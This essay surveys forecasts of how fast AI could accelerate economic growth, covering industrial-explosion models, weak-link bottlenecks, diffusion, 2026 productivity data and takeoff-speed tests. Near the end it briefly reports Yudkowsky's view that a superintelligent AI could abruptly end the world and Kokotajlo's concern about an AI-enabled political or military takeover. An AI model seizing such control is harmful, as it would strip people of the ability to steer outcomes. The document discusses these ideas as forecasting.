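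A more serious problem is that research employs few people. According to Erdil and Barnett, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI added the equivalent of 1% of all labour, spreading it across the economy would raise output by 0.6%. Using it all for research would increase research labour by 20%, which would eventually raise output by up to 2.4% if laboratories and equipment grew to match. Research could therefore be the better use for society while AI labour is scarce. Erdil and Barnett answer that companies keep only a small part of the benefits of their research, so they have more reason to use AI elsewhere.

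Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research. They therefore predicted a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, in which AI visibly displaces workers across the economy before it transforms science or causes explosive growth.

Critics replied that AI research could be an exception. Its researchers earn so much that even expensive AI could be worth using in their place. They can also tolerate failed attempts, so a system that occasionally has brilliant ideas is useful before it is reliable. Few regulations would prevent automation. The critics added that automating research on chips and weapons could matter more for national power than automating ordinary work, even if it added less to output.

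Events up to late 2026 support the critics' view of AI research. By August, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, and in November the company's model Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yet most executives surveyed in 2026 had seen no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. AI is spreading quickly, at a pace that a speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* podcast called "extraordinarily fast", but large waves of job displacement have not come before these advances in research.

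Erdil and Barnett's prediction has held up better in medicine, where laboratory work and trials still take most of the time. Their claim about economic value remains open because it concerns how much AI will eventually add to output, not which jobs it changes first.

The case for explosive growth doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called an intelligence explosion implausible but still expected the economy to eventually double every year or two.

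### How fast machines could copy themselves

Several writers use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of this growth from US government records of what industries buy from each other. Binder assumed that AI and robots could do all the work these industries need, using the production methods of 2017.

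An invented economy with a single product shows how the method works. The product serves both as a raw material and as a machine. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.4 units of inputs and needs 0.7 units of capital, of which 10% wears out each year. Replacing the worn-out capital takes 0.07 units, which leaves 0.53 units to build new capacity. Each additional unit of yearly output needs another 0.7 units of capital, so:

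growth rate = (1 − 0.4 − 0.07) / 0.7 ≈ 0.76, or about 76% a year

New machines immediately help to build the next ones, so the economy doubles in about 11 months. The doubling time depends heavily on how much capital production requires. If each unit of output needed 1.4 units of capital instead of 0.7, growth would fall to 33% a year and the economy would take about two years to double.

Binder did the same calculation for 402 industries at once. Steel mills need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need machinery. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, and the mix that allows it. In Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), that mix is very different from today's, with machinery rising from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Making robots accounts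 for only 1.4%.

The series adds sources of delay one at a time. The table shows how many years the economy takes to double once it has reached the best mix of industries.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories used as much as today | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing have a realistic cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
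| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The first four rows support Binder's headline result that the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The last row matters just as much, because the faster rates require the economy to reinvest everything beyond what it needs to keep running. Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Halving reinvestment doubles the doubling time, so this corresponds to ten months with full reinvestment. If full reinvestment instead gives the 1.2 years in the fourth row, reinvesting half gives about 28 months.

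The cost of robots and computing also matters more than the essay suggests. Binder writes in the essay that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth much, but in the technical series it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, with factories used as they are today and before counting any of the later delays.

Raw materials are a smaller obstacle, apart from oil. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so higher costs there have little effect. But building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. If factories ran day and night and there were no construction delays, switching entirely to solar power with batteries would reduce growth from 79% a year to 45%. That calculation includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed in the discussion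 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

Other assumptions make the estimate too slow. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. When the economy doubles every year, building a machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense if a cheaper one lasts ten. Older production methods could also become useful again, because they often used more labour and less machinery. A steel mill designed like one from 1947 might use robots where a modern mill has expensive equipment. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that such changes could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption. This estimate is less certain than the first because it extrapolates to prices far outside past experience.

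Binder's calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow doesn't show whether anyone would want it to grow that fast. One reader asked who would buy all the output if people kept control of the economy. Binder answers that firms and countries would reinvest to avoid falling behind their rivals. That is plausible for weapons and power stations, but the calculation doesn't establish it. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He said Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

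### The slow start

Today's economy has few robots and makes few of the machines needed to build them. It also produces too many consumer goods and services for rapid growth. Binder modelled the transition to rapid growth in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The model starts on the day AI can replace all labour and keeps people's consumption at its current level.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start out small and the economy can redirect resources to them. Electricity takes longer, since the power industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as a rough measure of the whole economy's size. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double if factories run day and night, and about four years with construction delays. If the economy also saves at most half its output and new capital takes six months to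 come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

In the model, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million by around the fourth year. An Epoch AI study of the supply chain found it plausible that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Binder treats this as a rough check on the model, although a surge in demand is an optimistic assumption.

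Demand for human workers could rise at first. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction crews, goods would become more expensive, and idle factories would reopen. Factory jobs might therefore boom before robots took them over.

Two of the model's assumptions could make this start look too quick. The model assumes the best possible investments across the economy, whereas real investors make mistakes and wait to see what others do. It also divides the economy into only 71 industries, which could hide a shortage of something specific. One reader suggested advanced chips, which come from a very complex industry with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the required capital to hold growth back, but conceded that he hadn't studied them in detail.

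### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Before robots are ready, AI could raise output by directing human workers. This is the first stage described in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the output of each worker, triple output through better management, and double the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs. Together, the three gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten.

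This estimate is probably too high. Davidson and Hadshar assume the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Binder cites US data in which a plant in the top tenth gets only about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the differences between plants to things like management that AI could improve. If AI closed a third of that 50% gap, output would rise by about 17% instead of tripling. The total gain would then be between fourfold and fivefold, even if there were enough machines for all the new manual workers.

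In the second stage, robots replace manual workers and factories can copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar compare the yearly output of US manufacturing with the value of its buildings and equipment, and find that the sector could produce as much capital as it already has in about two years. Running factories day and night and managing them better might shorten this to one year. Their second method estimates how long a robot takes to earn back its cost, and gives a similar result. They call the work a rough research note, and elsewhere in it they put the first doubling time at a few years instead of one.

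Davidson and Hadshar, unlike Binder, expect growth to accelerate as production experience makes robots cheaper. They guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, the following three take three months each, and the total time approaches six years. This growth is superexponential, as in Solomonoff's example, and it also has to stop accelerating when some step can't get any faster.

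The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger ones. Davidson and Hadshar cite living things as evidence of how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly. It doesn't show that anyone could design a fast-breeding machine that also builds power stations, though Binder's estimate doesn't depend on such a machine.

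### GATE and the gradual takeover of tasks

Binder's calculation starts when AI can already do all the work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the world economy, covers the years before that. In the model, the economy invests in chips and in better AI software and hardware. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

Under the default settings in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), tasks depend on each other, so the ones that only people can do limit how much the others can add to output. If AI labour becomes unlimited for 30% of tasks and the people who did them move to the other 70%, output rises by about 80% with the same stock of machines and buildings. If AI then takes over another 10% of tasks, output rises by nearly 30% more. Growth in the model can therefore be very fast long before full automation if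 AI takes over new tasks quickly.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30% a year, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. In a less favourable version, investors are uncertain, AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to other ones. Growth in that version is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

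Epoch AI says these results depend on the model's assumptions, and they shouldn't serve as forecasts. By default, the simulation predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

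A simpler explanation is that GATE makes replacing workers too easy. It assumes AI can do every task without a body, and Epoch AI itself links the enormous investment figures to the model's limitations. Spending trillions on chips would make much more sense if software alone could replace a plumber. But GATE also leaves out an important source of growth, technological progress outside AI.

### Can AI run cheap robots?

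Binder and Forethought expect robots to follow once AI can do human cognitive work. Binder argues that work people can do remotely already includes real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting how objects will move, so an AI that had mastered all of it should be able to operate a machine. Robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In Binder's view, these machines lacked a cheap and competent operator.

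The history of remote control shows that machines can do some skilled work without human hands on site. It is weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply. People mostly used remote control where nobody could safely go, so it seldom had to compete with an ordinary worker on speed or price.

Robots in 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can control robot arms and fly drones. These abilities fall well short of those needed to build and maintain a factory. In May 2025 Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made, and the world's stock of all robots had taken six years to double. Robots could spread much faster once they are more useful, but the yearly doubling in these estimates has not begun.

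Prices are easier to find than evidence of how much work a robot can do. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. The technical series puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and predicts that mass production will reduce it. At $30,000, a robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. A $100,000 robot that works a quarter as fast as a person takes about 18 months, not counting repairs. That could still be a good investment, but replacing each hour of human work would require about 13 times as much spending on robots as Binder assumes.

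The computing needed to run the robots is even more uncertain. Binder's central estimate is that one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. But plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. If the work takes 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, the server replaces only one or two workers. At about $70,000 a year per worker, it would take nearly five years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. Better software and chips could reduce that cost, but growth would then depend on research.

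Forethought expects AI to automate physical work after cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Progress so far fits that order, since AI is much better at mathematics and software than at laboratory work. AI engineers could help close the gap by designing better robots and training them in simulation. But companies would still have to test the robots on real jobs and build factories to make them, so robots could take years to become cheap and plentiful even after AI can do all remote work.

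## What slows the whole economy down

Even an economy with cheap robots and very capable AI could grow slowly. Some tasks, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links, may stay slow and limit everything that depends on them. Diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology, may also take years as firms put the new technology to use.

### Weak links

Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks and equals the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each, a and b:

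output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, output is 1. If AI increases *a* tenfold, output rises to 1.82. A thousandfold increase raises output to 1.998, and even an infinite *a* would only double it. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues used in their network model, output would be the square root of *a* × *b*, so a thousandfold increase in *a* would raise output about 32-fold.

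The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. It is 0 for things useful only in fixed proportions (like left and right shoes), 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 1 for Cobb–Douglas. When it is below 1, every task is a weak link, because too little of it holds back total output however abundant the rest becomes. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive.

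*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) works out what weak links imply for a research budget. About two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to people, and a third to equipment, buildings and materials. Suppose the harmonic mean applies and everything in that third becomes infinitely productive. Laboratories can then spend the whole budget on the tasks that people do, which gives those tasks 1.5 times as much money. The other tasks also stop holding research back, which speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. Research therefore goes 2.25 times as fast, at least until ideas get harder to find. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour inputs, because laboratories still need microscopes and particle accelerators, each factor falls to 1.2 and research goes 1.44 times as fast.

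AI can speed up research much more by taking over people's tasks. In the same model, if infinitely capable machines also did a quarter of what researchers do now, research would go four times as fast, and if they did 90%, it would go 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however good it is at them.

Some evidence supports using the harmonic mean. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that inputs in the median field depend on each other to roughly this degree. But they measured how results varied with the people on a team, and machines may combine with people differently.

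Faster research in a few fields also has a limited effect on the whole economy. Slow steps limit progress within each field, and the slowest fields then limit overall progress, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Similarly, a cure for cancer would add fewer years to the average life than one might hope, because people would still die of heart disease and dementia.

### A slow explosion

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) applied the weak-links model to the American economy with an elasticity of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks even stronger than the harmonic mean does. They first considered AI that becomes infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and infinite productivity in everything software does would raise GDP by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third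 of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20%.

The second result is very sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with 0.75 GDP would more than triple. The calculation also keeps the number of people doing other work fixed. If people moved from cognitive work to physical and personal work, and were equally good at it, the labour available for that work would double. By the same formula, GDP would then rise by about 48%. If the stock of machines and buildings doubled too, GDP would reach about 2.4 times its old level.

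Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Machines' productivity at their tasks also grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. Automation therefore raised growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

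The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's history is how they measured automation. They had ChatGPT list the important tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their lower limit for the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

The two then simulated the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but this takes well over a century.

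In the other simulation, all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Growth is 4.2% in 2020, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The feedback loop is about twice as strong as explosive growth requires, yet the explosion takes almost 40 years because people remain essential to some tasks until near the end.

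Growth in the fast simulation is already higher than in the actual economy, which grew by 2.2% in 2025. But the model probably understates how quickly research could speed up. It assumes that AI automates research and ordinary production at the same rate, whereas AI companies are automating their own research much faster than most firms are automating their work.

The figures are also preliminary. On March 11, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quoted the paper as predicting 4% more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. The fast simulation's growth rate for 2040 was 9.6% in the March 29 version and 13% by July, when Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discussed it.

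### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can still be explosive in an economy with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy described a simple model that shows why the pace matters (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*).

In this model, inventing new technology involves many tasks, and none can be skipped. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping growth at 2% takes 1% more hours of work on each task every year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the tasks that are left, each of those tasks gets 1% more workers a year, just enough to keep growth at 2%. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when automation continued for decades without speeding up growth.

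If AI takes over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, each task that people still do gets about 11% more workers a year, so progress speeds up. If ideas also get harder to find in proportion to progress, growth levels off at about 22% a year, where the added difficulty cancels out the gain from extra workers. In this model, growth settles at roughly twice the rate of automation. It keeps rising only if automation keeps speeding up or machines take over every task.

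Clancy also pointed out that the rewards for automating work had risen for a century and firms had spent ever more on research, yet growth had not increased. Besiroglu replied that AI could automate work faster than earlier inventions did. Those inventions replaced people in small parts of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, whereas an AI able to do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. More computing power can also replace some of the human ingenuity that automation used to require.

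Jones and Tonetti's results partly support Besiroglu. In their fast simulation, machines at first take over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%, and growth explodes even with an elasticity of 0.3. The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly AI will remove weak links than about whether they exist. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

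Binder replies that people freed from other work can relieve a bottleneck. If people must still do one task in 20 and all of them move to it, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite automation of the other 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold, but they hold the amount of human work on the remaining 5% fixed.

The 20-fold figure assumes that everyone can do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. If only one worker in four could learn such jobs, production could grow fivefold before it ran short of workers to do them. Extra workers also do little to shorten a step that takes a fixed time, such as a five-year drug trial. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that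 the last 5% of a process may consist of taste or bureaucracy.

Binder measures physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, while Jones and Tonetti estimate GDP, which values goods and services at their prices. Binder argues that a shortage of babysitters or doctors would not slow physical output. But as machines make goods cheaper, human services become relatively expensive and make up more of GDP, so factory output could grow 20-fold while GDP grew far less.

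Bottlenecks can also make the eventual change more sudden. In the example with two tasks, raising a to 1,000 leaves output just below 2. If AI later raises b to 1,000 too, output jumps to 1,000. Besiroglu expects such jumps whenever AI learns to do a task that has been holding back the rest.

### What evidence would decide

The most informative number would be the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation is the better guide if that share stays near 1.7%, but Davidson and Binder are probably right if it stays several times higher across most industries. AI has taken over research at Anthropic much faster than that, but one company's research is close to the best case for automation, and an economy with weak links depends most on its slowest industries.

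Researchers could also measure the elasticity directly. Jones suggests listing all the tasks in a field, comparing people and AI at each one, and changing the inputs experimentally to see how the final result responds. The AI benchmark PaperBench already splits the work of reproducing 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. Researchers would learn more about the economy from a similar list for drug development, but many of its tasks would need a laboratory.

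Spending is easier to observe. If AI did only a fixed set of weak-link tasks, its share of spending should fall as it gets cheaper. A rising share would suggest that AI is taking over new tasks. AI's share is rising, but much of the money is for data centres that companies are building for demand they expect later, so the rise isn't yet clear evidence of automation.

### AI as a normal technology

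Even when AI can do a task, people have to start using it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use those products, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. Rapid progress in AI models speeds up the invention of methods but may do little to speed up changes in organisations and laws.

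Safety is one reason for delay. A tool widely used in American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at one hospital. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to test new systems slowly. Developers also learn some things only once a system is in use. Those building self-driving cars had to test them on real roads for years, expanding gradually as they found and fixed rare failures.

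Organisations also take time to change. Early factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, as Mint (2026) recounts. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their floor plans around electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and would stop being normal if companies soon built and deployed a system that could. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive.

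Their critics think AI will spread faster than earlier technologies. The writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objected in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals in sensitive fields were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. Binder compares capable AI to newly arrived skilled workers, whom a firm can employ without redesigning its factory. He also argues that a few years of delay matter little, because nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for estimating how large the economy will eventually become, but a few years make a great difference to how much warning people will get.

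Technologik is more cautious and expects that getting around an obstacle will often take years too. In the 1990s Indian drug makers found much cheaper ways to make medicines, but needed years of trials and dealings with regulators before they changed the industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm and the rules are strict. It is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training. AI research could therefore speed up long before the rest of the economy does.

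But AI research depends on the wider economy for money. Technologik quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying he can't commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if revenue arrived a year later than he expected. Slow adoption would eventually limit how many chips AI companies can afford.

### How fast people are adopting AI

People have taken up AI quickly but use it for a small part of their work. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31% a year earlier. This estimate is by Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues, as reported by Mint. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

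Earlier technologies spread more slowly at first than generative AI. Bick and two co-authors estimated in 2024 that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet reached about 20% in two years, and personal computers reached the same share in three. Factories took far longer to adopt electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. Their share passed half only around 1920.

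These comparisons favour AI, because opening a chatbot is much easier than rewiring a factory. Most people already had the computer, internet connection and electricity they needed. A fairer comparison would start when firms reorganise their work around the technology, and most have barely begun. A study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others found that executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

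Hours of use can also understate AI's role. The measure was designed for people working with chatbots, and it can leave out the work of an agent that runs overnight after someone spends five minutes giving it instructions. That matters more in late 2026 than in mid-2025 because agents now do much more of the work, especially in software.

### What the productivity figures show

Productivity growth can look much faster in a single quarter than over a whole year. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but the increase over the whole year was only 2.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reported a similar pattern a year earlier, with a quarterly rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 and growth of 1.9%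 over the year.

Quarterly rates are also subject to large revisions. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, and in November the bureau raised the figure to 2.1%.

Productivity trends are clearer over longer periods. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but that improvement began three years before ChatGPT. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports the bureau's revised figures, which show growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth slowed while AI became more capable and more common. The national figures don't yet show an acceleration, though AI may still have had an effect, since many other things influence productivity.

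Economists should expect AI to have had only a small effect on national productivity so far. Studies of people using AI at work find average productivity gains of 15% to 30%. If the share of work hours involving AI rises by 1.6 percentage points, as it did between late 2024 and mid-2025, national productivity should rise by about 0.25% to 0.5%. Mint calls even this estimate too generous, because workers may not use all the time they save productively, and some spend it correcting poor AI output. At a gain of 25%, the share of hours would have to rise by four percentage points every year for AI to add one point to annual productivity growth.

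Spending on AI can raise measured productivity before anyone uses the technology well. When a company builds a data centre, the construction and equipment count as output but need few workers relative to their cost. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates their net contribution because it doesn't subtract imported chips. But research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity growth was close to zero without the effect of such investment. Both estimates predate the 2026 figures.

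Other causes of recent productivity growth have little to do with AI. Stricter immigration policy has reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and this raises average output per worker across the economy. A sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. Trade policy has also reduced firms' demand for workers, and some firms are delaying hiring because they don't know how many people they will need as they invest in AI.

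Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines. But the share had been falling for decades before chatbots, so the new low isn't good evidence of AI's effect.

Weak links and slow diffusion help explain why capable AI has so little effect on national output. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and software, which make up a small part of the economy. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make a product, and a new drug adds little until it passes its trials.

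If AI follows the pattern of computers, a larger effect might appear in ordinary industries. Much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s came from retail, where firms used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock. Similar changes in ordinary industries now would be stronger evidence of a broad acceleration than more spending on data centres. In manufacturing, output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

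## How fast the acceleration is forecast to be

The national figures show no acceleration yet, so its eventual speed can only be forecast. Some forecasters expect the American economy to keep growing by about 2.5% a year for decades, while others expect a century of technological progress within ten years. The gap partly reflects real disagreement about the future, and partly the difference between measuring economic growth and measuring technological progress.

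### Christiano's doubling test

Under Paul Christiano's 2018 test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. If output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is slow, because output had already risen 2.2-fold over the first four years. If growth in those four years is instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%, the takeoff is fast, because output rises only 1.5-fold before the year in which it doubles.

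Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people should be able to build very powerful AI some years before they build incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might raise economic growth to 50% a year before the stronger ones raised it to 100%. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until a superintelligent AI abruptly ended the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argued that a system with 95% of the final technology may have far less than 10% of its effect. His example was chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have built no nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers constantly work to make AI useful.

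Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked the rule against estimates of past world output. He looked for doublings that took n years and did not follow one that took 4n years or less. He found two, both before 3000 BC, one of which roughly coincided with the start of farming. A fast takeoff would therefore have no precedent in the past 5,000 years of those estimates. This is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because the oldest figures are very rough and farming may be the closest precedent for AI.

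### What GDP can miss

Kokotajlo later argued that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about when people lose the ability to steer the outcome, which could happen years before or after growth picks up. A political or military takeover could be quicker than raising world output, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs but could be worth the money to a government. Similarly, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth took off only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

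Steady progress can also look sudden when measured by GDP. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.5% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 2%. Total output rises by 6% in the first year and 44% in the second, then nearly quadruples in the third. Output does not double until the third year, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

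### Earlier signs of speed

Capability indices show acceleration sooner than GDP does. METR used benchmark scores of this kind to show that Anthropic's progress had sped up. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes the speed of such progress ("capabilities takeoff speed") from the speed at which AI's effect on the world grows ("impact takeoff speed"). A capability index can't measure impact takeoff speed, because one point on the index has no fixed value outside the tests.

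The cost of a fixed result is easier to interpret. For example, GPT-6 Astra did a day's worth of physics for less than $3. Anyone can compare that with a researcher's daily pay today and repeat the comparison next year, although a low cost doesn't show that anyone needed the result.

Measuring the time from discovery to use would capture delays that measuring costs would not. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took the rest of the time. If approval takes 300 days, using AI to design the vaccine instantly would make it available only one day sooner.

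The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that AI takes over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, physical technology changes little during the months when AI improves itself, and then centuries of progress arrive in months or even days. On the slow view, the same change takes years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or merely to prevent a slowdown.

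Cotra's gauge comes closest to measuring society-wide acceleration. If the price of batteries used to halve every eight years and now halved every two, battery makers would be making four years of progress, at the old rate, each year. Prices also fall because factories get bigger or governments pay subsidies, so a change in one technology would be weak evidence of society-wide acceleration, while the same change in dozens of unrelated technologies would be much stronger evidence.

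### The main forecasts

Dario Amodei predicted in October 2024 that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. His prediction allowed for delays from slow experiments and clinical trials.

In March 2025 Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought similarly forecast a century of progress in technology as a whole within a decade or less. They estimated that AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

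If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, a century of progress multiplies it by 2.7. Achieving the same increase in a decade takes growth of about 10.5% a year. If returns to research, r, are 0.32 for the whole economy, that increase requires about 22 times as much cumulative research effort as the world has put in so far. AI growing 25-fold a year could supply that much thinking within a few years of matching human researchers. Laboratories and clinical trials can't grow nearly as fast, so the forecast depends on how far better thinking can replace them.

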